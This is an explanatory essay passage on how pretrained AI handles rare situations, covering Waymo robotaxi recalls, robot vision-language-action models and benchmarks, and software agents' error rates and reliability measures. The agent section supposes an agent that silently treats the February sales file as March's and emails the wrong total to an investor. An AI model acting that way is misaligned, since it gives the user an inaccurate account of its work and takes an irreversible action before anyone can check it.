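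So the system produced a warning, but the car responded too weakly. A warning helps only if the developer has chosen a sensible threshold for acting on it. Suppose entering deep water is 50 times as bad as stopping for a harmless puddle, and p is the probability that the water is deep. Driving on has an expected harm of 50p and stopping has an expected harm of 1 − p, so the car should stop whenever p is above 1/51, or about 2%. If the developer set the threshold at 50% instead, the car would still drive into some floods even with a perfectly calibrated model.

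Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, it had applied an interim fix that used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

Floods stopped Waymo's cars again on 18 November, when heavy rain hit San Francisco. *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, describes one car blocking traffic at a flooded intersection and another disabled elsewhere in the city. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced the number of cars on the road, then paused the service at around 11 a.m. The press reports cited in the entry don't explain why the two cars stopped. The recall concerned faster roads, so these cars may have had a different problem.

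In both cases, Waymo's precaution was to keep cars away from the water. This form of abstention doesn't require the car to judge the scene correctly, but it works only for dangers that someone can forecast.

### Construction zones and closed freeway lanes

In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved how the fleet got information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction.

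A passenger quoted in The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* said there were construction signs and police lights ahead and the car "sped up". The recall report also describes the defect as cars entering construction zones and driving there "at speed".

According to the report, in the Bay Area events the system may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. If it didn't recognise the zone, broader pretraining might help, since the web contains many pictures of roadworks. But if it recognised the cones and ranked some other hazard as more important, a better image model might not change the car's behaviour.

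Waymo began updating the software on 3,871 vehicles on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones more reliably, give them priority over other hazards, and slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and let remote staff do more if a car entered one.

The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a software update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". The three cars on 9 November entered lanes marked with cones three days after that update.

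Waymo said these 11 events involved no injuries or collisions. It recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet, and stopped all freeway driving until it had a permanent remedy. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo described the circumstances as unusual and was still developing the remedy in late November.

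Road closures are common, but each has its own arrangement of cones, signs and vehicles, so a familiar category can still include many rare situations. Waymo's engineers had plenty of recordings of closures, and construction is one of the categories in the WOD-E2E dataset. Even so, fixing the layouts that caused trouble in spring didn't prevent failures in autumn.

### A moving roadblock

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways before the company filed the November recalls. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department cited three cars that entered construction zones near Burlingame and another that tried to pass a police car performing a traffic break.

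Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a police car with flashing lights zigzags slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it, so workers can clear debris or an accident further ahead. According to Rivers, the Waymo tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks before moving to California and was confused by the first one, but slowed down and stayed behind the police car anyway. General knowledge about police cars is enough to suggest staying back, and supporters of broad pretraining hope it will help AI models respond the same way. Waymo's vision-language model probably has that knowledge, because the web contains so much text and video about police. The incident shows that having such a model in the system doesn't guarantee a sensible response. The model may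 have misread the scene, responded too late, or given a good output that the rest of the software overrode.

### Instructions that outlast what the camera sees

The second November recall concerned people directing traffic by hand. A Waymo was following an officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly obstructed the officer, and the car was then involved in a collision. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The software may have treated the instruction as finished once the officer was out of view. Waymo completed a software update for this problem on 6 November, about two weeks before announcing the recall.

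Waymo's cars had shown a similar weakness around school buses a year earlier. In the US, drivers generally have to stop while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that were stopped or stopping for a bus and then drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its arm. The report also mentions features designed to keep Waymo's cars from impeding priority vehicles. If one of these features contributed, a rule written for one situation helped cause a failure in another, and even extensive knowledge about buses might not have prevented it.

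Waymo's software update for school buses may not have worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the regulator began examining the update on 6 November 2026, in a query covering 2,895 vehicles. Waymo said all its cars had the new software by 17 November 2025, but most of the reported incidents happened after that date.

The cars did the right thing at first in these cases, so they had presumably recognised the officer or the bus. A car's model could get full marks on a test of naming the objects in a single image, and the car could still drive off too early. Pretraining on captioned pictures can teach a model what a stop arm looks like, but the driving software also has to remember that the arm was out a moment ago and keep waiting.

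### When stopping is also dangerous

When a driverless car is uncertain, stopping often reduces the risk, but this depends on where it stops. On 17 November, a Waymo became stranded on trolley tracks at a crossing in central San Diego. With the gates down and the warning lights flashing, it reversed through a gate arm and broke it to get clear, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*. No train was reported to have hit the car. By then, breaking the gate arm may well have been the best option left. The serious mistake was being on the tracks at all, and there is no published explanation of how that happened or what Waymo changed afterwards.

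Handing a difficult case to a person has limits too. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, recalls that many Waymo cars froze during a power cut across San Francisco in December 2025. According to an earlier report from the same outlet, the cars had been seeking confirmation from remote staff at intersections. It is cautious for one car to request help when the traffic lights are out, but when hundreds send requests at once, the staff can't answer quickly and the waiting cars block the streets. A developer therefore has to consider how many cars will need help at the same time, as well as how often each one needs it.

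Stopped cars can also get in the way of emergency responders. Maxwell's article, which summarises a CNN investigation, reports that city leaders in Austin alleged that Waymo's cars obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March 2026.

### Safer on average

This is all consistent with Waymo's claim to have far fewer crashes than human drivers. Waymo researchers including Kristofer Kusano and John Scanlon compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human crash rates for the same kinds of vehicle and road in the same places. Reported-injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent for Waymo (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types they examined was significantly more frequent. But the comparison ended before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, so it provides little evidence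 about safety on the roads where cars later entered closed lanes.

More recently, Waymo has said that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Press articles often repeat the figure without a mileage or a confidence interval, and the interval matters because serious crashes are rare. If the robotaxis had two serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 40, that would be a 95% reduction, but the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 99%. Even an 82% reduction would be a large improvement in safety.

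A fleet can achieve this and still be much worse than human drivers in unusual scenes, because those scenes contribute so little to the total. The figures below are invented, and assume that 0.01% of miles involve a rare scene and that in those scenes the robotaxis have 20 times as many serious crashes as human drivers.

| Type of driving | Miles | Serious crashes, human drivers | Serious crashes, robotaxis |
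|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99,990,000 | 20 | 1 |
| Rare scenes | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| All | 100,000,000 | 20.01 | 1.2 |

The robotaxis have 94% fewer serious crashes overall. This figure counts every crash, so it is the right one for passengers as a whole, but it depends on the mix of roads. If Waymo expanded into places where rare scenes were ten times as common, and nothing else changed, the reduction would shrink to 85%. Waymo is expanding quickly, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) connects new situations that its cars "have no script to handle" with the company's growth to 15 US cities.

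Crash statistics also leave out dangerous events that don't end in a crash. The 11 closed-lane events in October and November didn't add to Waymo's crash rate, although California considered them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The lack of collisions is only weak evidence that entering a closed lane is safe. Even if each entry had a 24% chance of causing a collision, there would be about a 5% chance that 11 independent entries caused none.

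These events were also not fully independent. The recall documents and Rivers's account together describe 24 entries into closed lanes or construction zones between April and November, at least 15 of them on three days. When thousands of cars run the same software and one drives into a closure, the next to arrive may do the same. When a human driver misses the cones, the next driver will often notice them. An advantage of shared software is that a successful fix reaches the whole fleet within days.

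Bryant Walker Smith, a researcher on autonomous vehicles whom Maxwell cites, argues that robotaxis replace one set of transport problems with another. This fits the evidence better than calling them simply safe or unsafe. Waymo's cars avoid many ordinary crashes because they have no driver who could be drunk or looking at a phone, but they make some mistakes that an attentive person would rarely make. Waymo told CNN that such incidents happen on a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

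Hogan's criticism is more specific. Driving is partly social, since people wave each other through and improvise when the traffic lights fail, and Hogan expects Waymo to have to solve these situations one at a time. Hogan also thinks Waymo's cars are good at avoiding collisions, so the two views of the fleet are compatible. But if Hogan is right that each situation needs its own fix, broad pretraining has so far given the cars less common sense than supporters of pretraining hoped.

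### Why outsiders can't trace a failure to pretraining

In its recall reports to NHTSA on flooding and construction zones, Waymo described what the cars did but not which part of the software led them to do it. It left the space for the cause of the defect blank and named the whole automated driving system as the defective component.

The construction-zone failures could have happened in several ways that an observer at the roadside could not tell apart. The vision-language model might have classified a closed lane as open, which would support the critics of pretraining. It might have identified the closure correctly while a faster component steered the car between the cones, in which case pretraining helped but not enough. The software might never have called the model. A closure missing from the map or a mistake by remote staff could also have contributed.

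Waymo's fixes don't show which explanation is right either. In June it changed recognition, priorities, speed, operations and remote assistance within a few weeks. The failures returned, which suggests that the changes together were insufficient, but doesn't show which of them fell short. Even if the failures had stopped, nobody outside the company could have said which change was responsible.

The recall reports also list only the closures that Waymo's cars entered, not how many they handled correctly, so we can't calculate a failure rate. A comparison with people would need the same rate for human drivers, who also drive into construction zones. If Waymo's cars are worse than people at closed lanes, we can't tell without these rates whether that is true in general or only at particular layouts.

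The most direct comparison would be with a fleet whose models were not pretrained, but no company runs one with the same sensors and maps on the same roads. Waymo's older software is a poor substitute because the company has since changed much else and added freeways and new cities.

Waymo could come much closer to an answer by replaying the sensor recordings from each incident in simulation, with and without the vision-language model's output, to see whether the car still entered the closed lane. It would have to do the same for closures that its cars handled well, since a component that causes one failure may prevent many others. It could also check whether the model had identified the cones, the police car or the deep water before the car acted. Regulators could ask for these results as part of a recall.

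## Robots given objects and rooms absent from their training

Researchers who build household robots have published experiments in which they train several versions of one model, leave pretraining or web data out of some, and give every version the same unfamiliar objects. Because the robots have to handle the objects, these experiments also show whether a model that can identify a funnel can pick one up. Nobody outside Waymo can run a similar comparison on its cars, since that would require removing the pretrained part of its software.

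### How pictures and words become movements

Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind built RT-2, an early vision-language-action model, by training a pretrained vision-language model to output robot movements in the same form as text. Each output is a string of eight whole numbers. Six set how far to shift and turn the robot's hand, one sets how far the gripper opens, and one marks the end of the task. Apart from the end marker, each number has 256 possible values. If the full range of a sideways shift were 20 cm, each step would be about 0.8 mm. The arm makes the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats. The largest version had 55 billion parameters and completed only one to three cycles a second.

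π0.5 is a 2025 model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that splits the work in two. As Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) explain in *π0.5*, the model receives camera images and a request such as "clean the bedroom", and first writes the next step as text, for instance "pick up the pillow". It then turns that step into one second of movement. In probabilities:

P(step and movement | images, request) = P(step | images, request) × P(movement | images, step)

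The request doesn't appear in the last term, so if the model writes the wrong step, the arms will carry out the wrong step.

A smaller network called the action expert starts from random numbers and refines them ten times to produce the movement. In training, researchers mix a recorded movement a with random noise ω to get τa + (1 − τ)ω, where τ runs from 0 to 1, and the network learns to predict ω − a. If the recorded movement is 2 cm, the noise is 10 cm and τ is 0.5, the mixture is 6 cm and the correct prediction is 8 cm. Noise makes up half of the mixture, so subtracting half of the 8 cm from the mixture gives the recorded 2 cm. This method is faster than writing movements out as text, and it isn't limited to 256 values.

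Pretrained knowledge can help this model choose a sensible step and find the object it names. The action expert lacks this knowledge at first because it starts robot training with random weights. Robot training can also erase pretrained knowledge, as fine-tuning did in the driving models that stopped mentioning objects they had once described.

### What RT-2 gained from the web

RT-2's robot data came from 13 robots that worked in an office kitchen over 17 months. The recordings cover seven skills, such as picking up an object or opening a drawer. Brohan and colleagues compared RT-2 with RT-1, an earlier model that learned from the same robot data without vision-language pretraining. On familiar tasks, the largest RT-2 succeeded 91% of the time and RT-1 succeeded 92% of the time. The table shows success rates with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms.

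| Model | Parameters | Vision-language pretraining | Data during robot training | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 35 million | No | Robot | 32% |
| RT-2's design | 5 billion | No | Robot | 9% |
| RT-2 | 5 billion | Yes | Robot | 42% |
| RT-2 | 5 billion | Yes | Robot and web | 44% |
| RT-2 | 55 billion | Yes | Robot | 52% |
| RT-2 | 55 billion | Yes | Robot and web | 62% |

The rise from 9% to 42% comes from pretraining, because the network and the robot data are the same in both cases. But a developer who couldn't use pretraining would be unlikely to choose a five-billion-parameter network for so little robot data, so RT-1 is the more realistic comparison. RT-2 beat it by 10 to 12 points at 5 billion parameters and by 20 to 30 points at 55 billion. Continuing to train on web data alongside the robot data helped the larger model most, and Brohan and colleagues attribute this to reduced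 forgetting.

Models with other kinds of pretraining did much worse. R3M, which learned to represent images by training on videos of human activities, succeeded in 12% of the unfamiliar cases, and VC-1, another pretrained image model, in 10%. Both also did worse than RT-1 on familiar tasks, so the way these systems used their pretraining may explain their low scores.

RT-2's advantage was larger when the instruction itself required knowledge that the robot data lacked. For example, Brohan and colleagues asked the robots to move a can to a picture of Taylor Swift, or an apple to a cup of the same colour. The largest RT-2 model succeeded in 60% of these tasks and RT-1 in 17%.

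RT-2 gained no new physical skills from the web data. It did badly at holding objects by the handle, wiping with a towel and folding, none of which the robot data had prepared it for. In one test, a version of RT-2 trained to push small blocks had to push a pen and a banana. It moved to the correct object each time, but the pen rolled off the table, and it pushed the banana at a point too far from its centre of mass. Brohan and colleagues think the cause was a lack of variety in the skills the robot data covered.

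RT-2 also had no way to signal uncertainty about what an object was or how to hold it, because the software restricted its output during robot tasks to numbers that encoded valid movements.

### Removing web data from π0.5

Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on far more varied robot data. About 400 hours came from two-armed wheeled robots working in about 100 homes. These recordings made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from other robots, descriptions of the steps in household tasks, and web data such as captioned pictures.

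Black and colleagues tested the model in three real homes and a set of mock rooms, none of which appeared in its training data. It put dishes in sinks, clothes in laundry baskets and items in drawers, and many of these tasks took two to five minutes. In a separate experiment, they varied the number of homes in the wheeled robots' training data from 3 to 104. Performance generally improved with more homes, and the version trained on 104 homes did about as well as one trained in the test rooms.

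Black and colleagues then removed one source of training data at a time and asked the robot to move a named object from a group of five. Some objects were new examples of familiar kinds, such as cups and scissors. Others were kinds that did not appear in the robot data: a funnel, a pill bottle, a lighter, a grill lighter and safety goggles. The results are in *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model.

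| Training data | Familiar kinds, right object chosen | Familiar kinds, task completed | New kinds, right object chosen | New kinds, task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 86% | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| No web data | 86% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| No laboratory data from other robots | 74% | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| No data from fixed robots in other homes | 66% | 57% | 33% | 31% |

(The full model scored higher on new kinds than on familiar ones, but the two tests used different objects and partly different tasks, so only the figures within a column are comparable.)

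Without web data, the model did as well as before on familiar kinds of object, but its completion rate on tasks with new kinds fell by 20 percentage points, mostly because it chose the wrong object. Supporters of broad pretraining predict this pattern.

But removing the recordings from fixed robots in other homes lowered the score on the same test by 63 points. This version chose the right object only 33% of the time, although it still learned from web data and from wheeled robots in about 100 homes. The researchers had placed the requested object further away than the other four, so that a robot that ignored the instruction would choose it about 20% of the time. Web data therefore did little to help the robot find new kinds of object without the fixed robots' recordings.

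The 20-point figure measures the value of continuing to use web data during robot training. Every version of π0.5, including the "no web data" one, started from a vision-language model already trained on the web, so the full effect of pretraining could be larger. RT-2's comparison with a network trained from scratch is a better guide to the full effect, although its robot data was much narrower.

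Removing web data made no statistically significant difference overall to performance on complete household chores. Each version attempted each of four chores only ten times, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Performance dropped substantially on only one chore, putting items in drawers, which involved the widest range of objects.

Web data did matter when the model had to decide what to do next. Results were significantly worse when a version trained without web data chose the steps and the full model carried them out. But general knowledge alone wasn't enough. GPT-4 produced the worst results of any method for choosing steps, even though Black and colleagues gave it a description of the task and a list of common steps. The full π0.5 model also got better results choosing the steps itself than when a human expert chose them, although people know how to tidy a kitchen. The best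 instructions probably depend on what the robot's movement system can do, which neither GPT-4 nor the expert could learn from the web.

π0.5 still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and it sometimes opened and closed a drawer repeatedly while putting things away. The experiments measured how much of a task the robot completed, not whether it could tell that it was failing. Physical Intelligence mentions that robots could ask for help in unfamiliar situations, but only as a possibility for the future.

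### Protecting pretrained knowledge during robot training

π0, the model before π0.5, sometimes ignored its instructions. Asked to put a spoon in a bin, it picked up a piece of rubbish instead. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace this to the action expert. Its weights are random at first, so its early predictions are poor. Training corrects them by adjusting the action expert and also the vision-language model that feeds it. These adjustments can damage what the vision-language model learned from the web.

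Freezing the vision-language model would prevent the damage, but Driess and colleagues report 0% performance when they froze it. Web training hadn't prepared the model to represent the details a robot needs to move precisely. Freezing worked well in Dong and colleagues' driving experiment, but a driving path doesn't require the fine control needed to open a drawer or fold a shirt.

Their alternative, knowledge insulation, trains the vision-language model to predict movements as text-like codes, much as RT-2 did. The action expert learns to produce smooth movements from the same recordings. In ordinary training, the vision-language model's weights change in response to two sources of error:

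adjustment = correction for its own errors + correction for the action expert's errors

Knowledge insulation deletes the second term. The action expert can still use everything the vision-language model represents, but its errors no longer change that model. The first term remains, so the vision-language model still learns about movement from the coded recordings, which it could not do if it were frozen. Driess and colleagues also mix in web data, so the model keeps practicing describing pictures and answering questions.

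In a kitchen absent from the training data, the insulated model was the best of those tested at putting a requested item in a drawer. It also learned faster than π0, which needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance at clearing a table. The advantage was less clear on DROID, a set of tabletop tasks, where the insulated model scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with an uncertainty of 0.09.

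Web data and insulation both help a model follow instructions, and a model trained with web data could follow them well even without insulation. Web data was particularly important when the robot had to find objects it had never handled. Even with both, the model sometimes ignored instructions, probably because of patterns in the robot data, Driess and colleagues think. If every recording in a certain kitchen shows a robot clearing plates, a model can learn to clear plates there whatever the instruction.

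### Do failing models repeat memorised movements?

Many researchers test robot models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* and *LIBERO-Plus*, both from 2025, alter its scenes to find out what high scores on the original tasks mean. *LIBERO-PRO* argues that scores above 90% "largely reflect rote memorization" of fixed links between training scenes and movements.

LIBERO-PRO alters the objects, moves them, rewords the instruction without changing its meaning, or sets a different task. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes the official procedure, which runs 200 attempts for each kind of change in each of four groups of tasks. Separate results for each change help to identify why a model fails. For example, a model that has memorised where to reach may cope with an object of a new colour but miss one that has moved, while a model that does not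 use the instruction may do well until the same scene comes with a different task.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes seven aspects of a robot's tasks: the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the instruction, the lighting, the background, the amount of image noise and the layout of the objects. OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, succeeded in only 15.6% of the altered tasks. Its successor, OpenVLA-OFT, did much better, but its score was still more than a quarter lower than on the unaltered tasks. *RoboSeed* and *ΔWAM* (both October 2026) give results for newer models.

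| Model | Original LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.6% |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8% | 80.0% |
| π0.5 | – | 85.7% |
| ΔWAM | 98.2% | 87.8% |

The original OpenVLA-OFT score averages four figures that Driess and colleagues list, so it may come from a slightly different version of the model than the LIBERO-Plus score.

OpenVLA-OFT's results for each kind of change give some indication of what it had memorised.

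| What changed | Success, OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|
| Background | 93.3% |
| Lighting | 88.7% |
| Instruction | 79.5% |
| Image noise | 75.8% |
| Object layout | 74.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 56.4% |
| Robot's starting position | 31.9% |

OpenVLA-OFT seems to have learned to respond to particular views of a scene with particular movements, and to adjust those movements to a limited extent. It did best with new backgrounds and worst when its arm started somewhere else. A robot that repeated a fixed series of movements would show the same pattern, because those movements would still work against a new background but not from a new starting position. But repetition alone doesn't explain why OpenVLA-OFT failed in almost half of the cases where the camera was moved, since the same movements would still have worked. It also succeeded in 74% of cases with a new layout, which repetition alone could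 explain only if the target usually stayed in place.

Much of this weakness has since disappeared. ΔWAM succeeded in 96.2% of cases with a new starting position and 91.2% with a changed instruction, though its developers say that changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of the scene remain unsolved. ABot-M0, which had no extra training on the altered scenes, lost 11 points on tasks that test spatial relations and 22 on those that vary the goal.

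LIBERO-Plus doesn't show whether broad pretraining made these models better or worse, because it doesn't compare any of them with a version of the same model that lacked it. ΔWAM came first without the large-scale pretraining on robot data that several of its competitors had, but that doesn't show whether pretraining on the web helps. The fall in OpenVLA-OFT's score shows that web pretraining didn't prevent it from forming narrow habits during fine-tuning. Pretrained image classifiers had the same problem when their fine-tuning data contained a misleading pattern.

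### New tasks for π0.7

Physical Intelligence addressed such habits in π0.7, a model it announced in April 2026. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes how the model uses knowledge insulation and trains on a wider range of material, including videos of people doing household tasks. It also learns from failed attempts, labeled for speed, quality and mistakes. When the robot is working, its instructions specify high quality and no mistakes.

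Researchers tested whether π0.7 could act against the patterns in its training data. The recordings only showed robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, and in the test the robot had to do the reverse. Earlier models had trouble with this. π0.7 did much better, but it needed help from a second model, which generates an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later. The robot then moves to make the real scene match the image.

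The picture-drawing model was first pretrained on web images, which gives web knowledge another way to influence the robot's movements. The instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify where the gripper should go, but a picture can show it. A wrong picture could also lead the robot to the wrong result.

In four kitchens and two bedrooms new to it, π0.7 followed a much larger share of instructions than π0.5. Ai and colleagues report that success rates are often above 90% on tasks seen in training, and between 60% and 80% on unseen tasks or familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot. That is strong performance without direct training, but a household robot that fails at one new task in four would still need supervision.

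One of the new tasks was to put a sweet potato in an air fryer. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), reports that the robot did part of this unaided after some false starts, and did much better when a person talked it through the steps. Physical Intelligence searched the training data for air fryers and found two episodes in which a different robot pushed the basket closed, plus some recordings in an open dataset. The company thinks the model's knowledge of air fryers probably came from both robot recordings and web pretraining.

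π0.7 also folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all its recordings of folding laundry came from smaller robots. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced human operators, who steered the same arms remotely and had never folded shirts with them either, succeeded 80.6% of the time. The model held the gripper vertically, which suits the larger arms, whereas operators of the smaller robots had often tilted it. So a model can adapt a movement to a new body, at least when it has plenty of practice with a related one.

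Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure which tasks are really new, because the training set is so large that it may contain related skills under other names. They argue that this makes little practical difference if users can get useful new behaviour without collecting more data. But it makes failures harder to predict, since nobody can tell in advance whether a new appliance resembles something in the training data.

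### Can text and images teach a robot to move?

Black and colleagues argue that knowledge from the web and from other robots carries over to new homes when training combines it with sufficiently varied robot data. Brohan and colleagues expected words and visual concepts to transfer from the web to RT-2, but not new motions, and their results agreed. The two groups, which share several members, including Chelsea Finn, Karol Hausman and Sergey Levine, both expect web data to help a robot work out what to do and the physical skill to come from other data.

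The experiments suggest that web data helps robots identify unfamiliar objects more than it helps them handle objects. It helped π0.5 find a funnel but made almost no difference to how well it handled familiar kinds of object. The frozen vision-language model in the work by Driess and colleagues kept all its web knowledge but couldn't do the tasks.

π0.7 is harder to classify. It pressed the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a cooker and spun a desk fan, although Physical Intelligence had collected no robot data for these tasks. Someone who doubts that web data can teach movement could reply that the robot had practised pushing, scooping and turning in other settings. Ai and colleagues provide some support for this reply. They removed the 20% of the robot data with the greatest variety of tasks, and the model did substantially worse on new tasks than when they removed a random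 20%. The variety of the robot data therefore contributed to these skills, though the experiment can't show whether web data contributed too.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the robot data other sources could replace. Still pictures and captions seldom show how hard to grip a pen or how a towel folds. Videos of people show much more of this, and Brohan and colleagues suggested them in 2023 as a possible source of new skills. π0.7 was trained on such videos, but its main experiments don't separate the effect of the videos from that of the robot recordings. One could test this directly by training the same model with and without the videos, then asking it for a movement that appears only in them.

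Most of the evidence on unfamiliar homes comes from Physical Intelligence's own tests, on tasks the company chose. Other groups may soon be able to add to it. In October 2026, the company began offering its latest models through a trial service that lets outside developers fine-tune them and run them on their own robots. These developers could test the models with objects and rooms the company didn't select, but to measure what pretraining adds, they would also need versions of the models trained without it.

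## Software agents that meet an unexpected obstacle

A software agent is a language model that works on a computer over many steps, such as reading files, searching the web, running code or sending emails. After each step, it receives the result and chooses what to do next. An agent's mistakes can be much harder to spot than a household robot's, such as picking up the wrong object.

Suppose someone asks an agent to total a company's sales for March, and the March file is missing. The agent could look for the file elsewhere, ask the user, or report that it can't finish. It could also assume that the February file is really the March file with the wrong name. The total will then be wrong even if every later step is correct. The agent may also email the total to an investor before anyone checks it, whereas a chat assistant would state its assumption in an answer that the user could question.

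### How errors compound

Suppose each step has an independent 99% chance of being right, and one uncorrected error ruins the task. An agent that never repairs its errors then has a 0.99ⁿ chance of completing n steps correctly. An agent that notices and repairs nine errors out of ten averages one uncorrected error per thousand steps, so its chance is 0.999ⁿ.

| Steps | No errors repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
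|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Real tasks can often tolerate more errors than this, because many errors do little harm. But real errors also tend to lead to more errors. An agent that has opened the wrong file will probably go on using it. Similarly, in Chakrabarti's experiments, a false claim in a long answer made further false claims more likely. On these assumptions, repairing nine out of ten errors helps as much as making one-tenth as many errors.

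### Succeeding every time

An agent that usually finishes a task may still be too unreliable to work alone. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass^k = p^k

At 90% success per attempt, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

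In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline or an online shop. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the company's policies while it changes bookings or orders. The test checks whether the company's database ends up in the correct state. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded on less than half of the tasks. Its pass^8 for the shop, meaning the chance that it succeeds in all eight attempts at the same task, was below 25%. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so pass^8 is more useful today as a measure than these scores are.

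A benchmark's pass^k is the average over all its tasks, and it depends on how the failures are spread across them. The table compares two invented agents that both succeed 90% of the time. One has a 90% chance of success on every task. The other always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails the rest.

| Attempts | 90% chance on every task | Always or never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
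| 2 | 81% | 90% |
| 4 | 66% | 90% |
| 8 | 43% | 90% |

The agent that always completes some tasks and never completes others looks far more reliable, but it may be the worse choice for a customer with a rare request. If the tasks it never completes are the unusual ones, trying again won't help that customer. A high pass^8 is therefore evidence that an agent is consistent, but it gives little information about which situations the agent can handle.

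### Systematic and erratic failures

*The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from January 2026, asks which of these patterns becomes more common as models grow and tasks get harder. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

On a multiple-choice question, bias is a tendency to pick the same wrong answer, and variance is a tendency to pick inconsistently. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

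Suppose the agent finds the sales file missing many times, and each time has four possible responses, one of them right. The squared error is 2 for each wrong choice and 0 for each right one.

| What the agent does | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the February file | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0% |
| Right 60% of the time, February file 40% | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
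| Picks each response 25% of the time | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |

The paper found that failures became more erratic the longer models spent reasoning and acting, even after controlling for task difficulty. In a synthetic test, variance also came to account for most of the error as models grew larger. The paper compares such failures to industrial accidents rather than to the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

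Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model improves. If total error falls from 1.0 to 0.4 and that share rises from 40% to 70%, the error from variance still falls, from 0.40 to 0.28.

Erratic failures are also easier to detect than consistent ones. A user can run the sales report twice and compare the totals, just as asking chat assistants the same question twice exposed many of their wrong answers. But if the agent uses the February file every time, the totals will match and both will be wrong. Running the agent again also doesn't help much after an irreversible action, such as sending an email.

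### Stating the right rule and acting against it

Agents can also fail when they have worked out what to do. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) calls this the knowing-doing gap and studies it in simple games. In one kind, the multi-armed bandit, a player chooses among several levers with unknown average rewards. It has to divide its turns between the lever that has given the best rewards so far and others that may be better.

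A standard rule handles this by adding a bonus for levers the player has seldom tried:

value of a lever = its average reward so far + √(2 ln t ÷ n)

Here t is the number of turns so far and n is the number of times the player has pulled that lever. Suppose that after 20 turns, lever A has paid an average of 0.60 over 16 pulls and lever B an average of 0.50 over 4. Under the rule, A's value is 0.60 + 0.61 = 1.21 and B's is 0.50 + 1.22 = 1.72, so the player should pull B. A model with a knowing-doing gap might do this calculation correctly and then pull A.

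Schmied and colleagues describe two other failures that lead to poor choices. Greediness means settling too early on the best option found so far. Frequency bias means repeating whichever action appears most often in the record of the game, even if it has brought low rewards. Both could hurt an agent in a rare situation, where the best response may be one it has seldom or never tried.

To address this, they had models write out their reasoning before each move, then used reinforcement learning to favour the reasoning and moves that earned more reward. The models explored more, and the gap between what they knew and what they did narrowed. The experiments covered two kinds of bandit problem and noughts and crosses, where the reward is clear and arrives quickly. An office agent seldom gets such clear, quick feedback, so training it this way would be harder.

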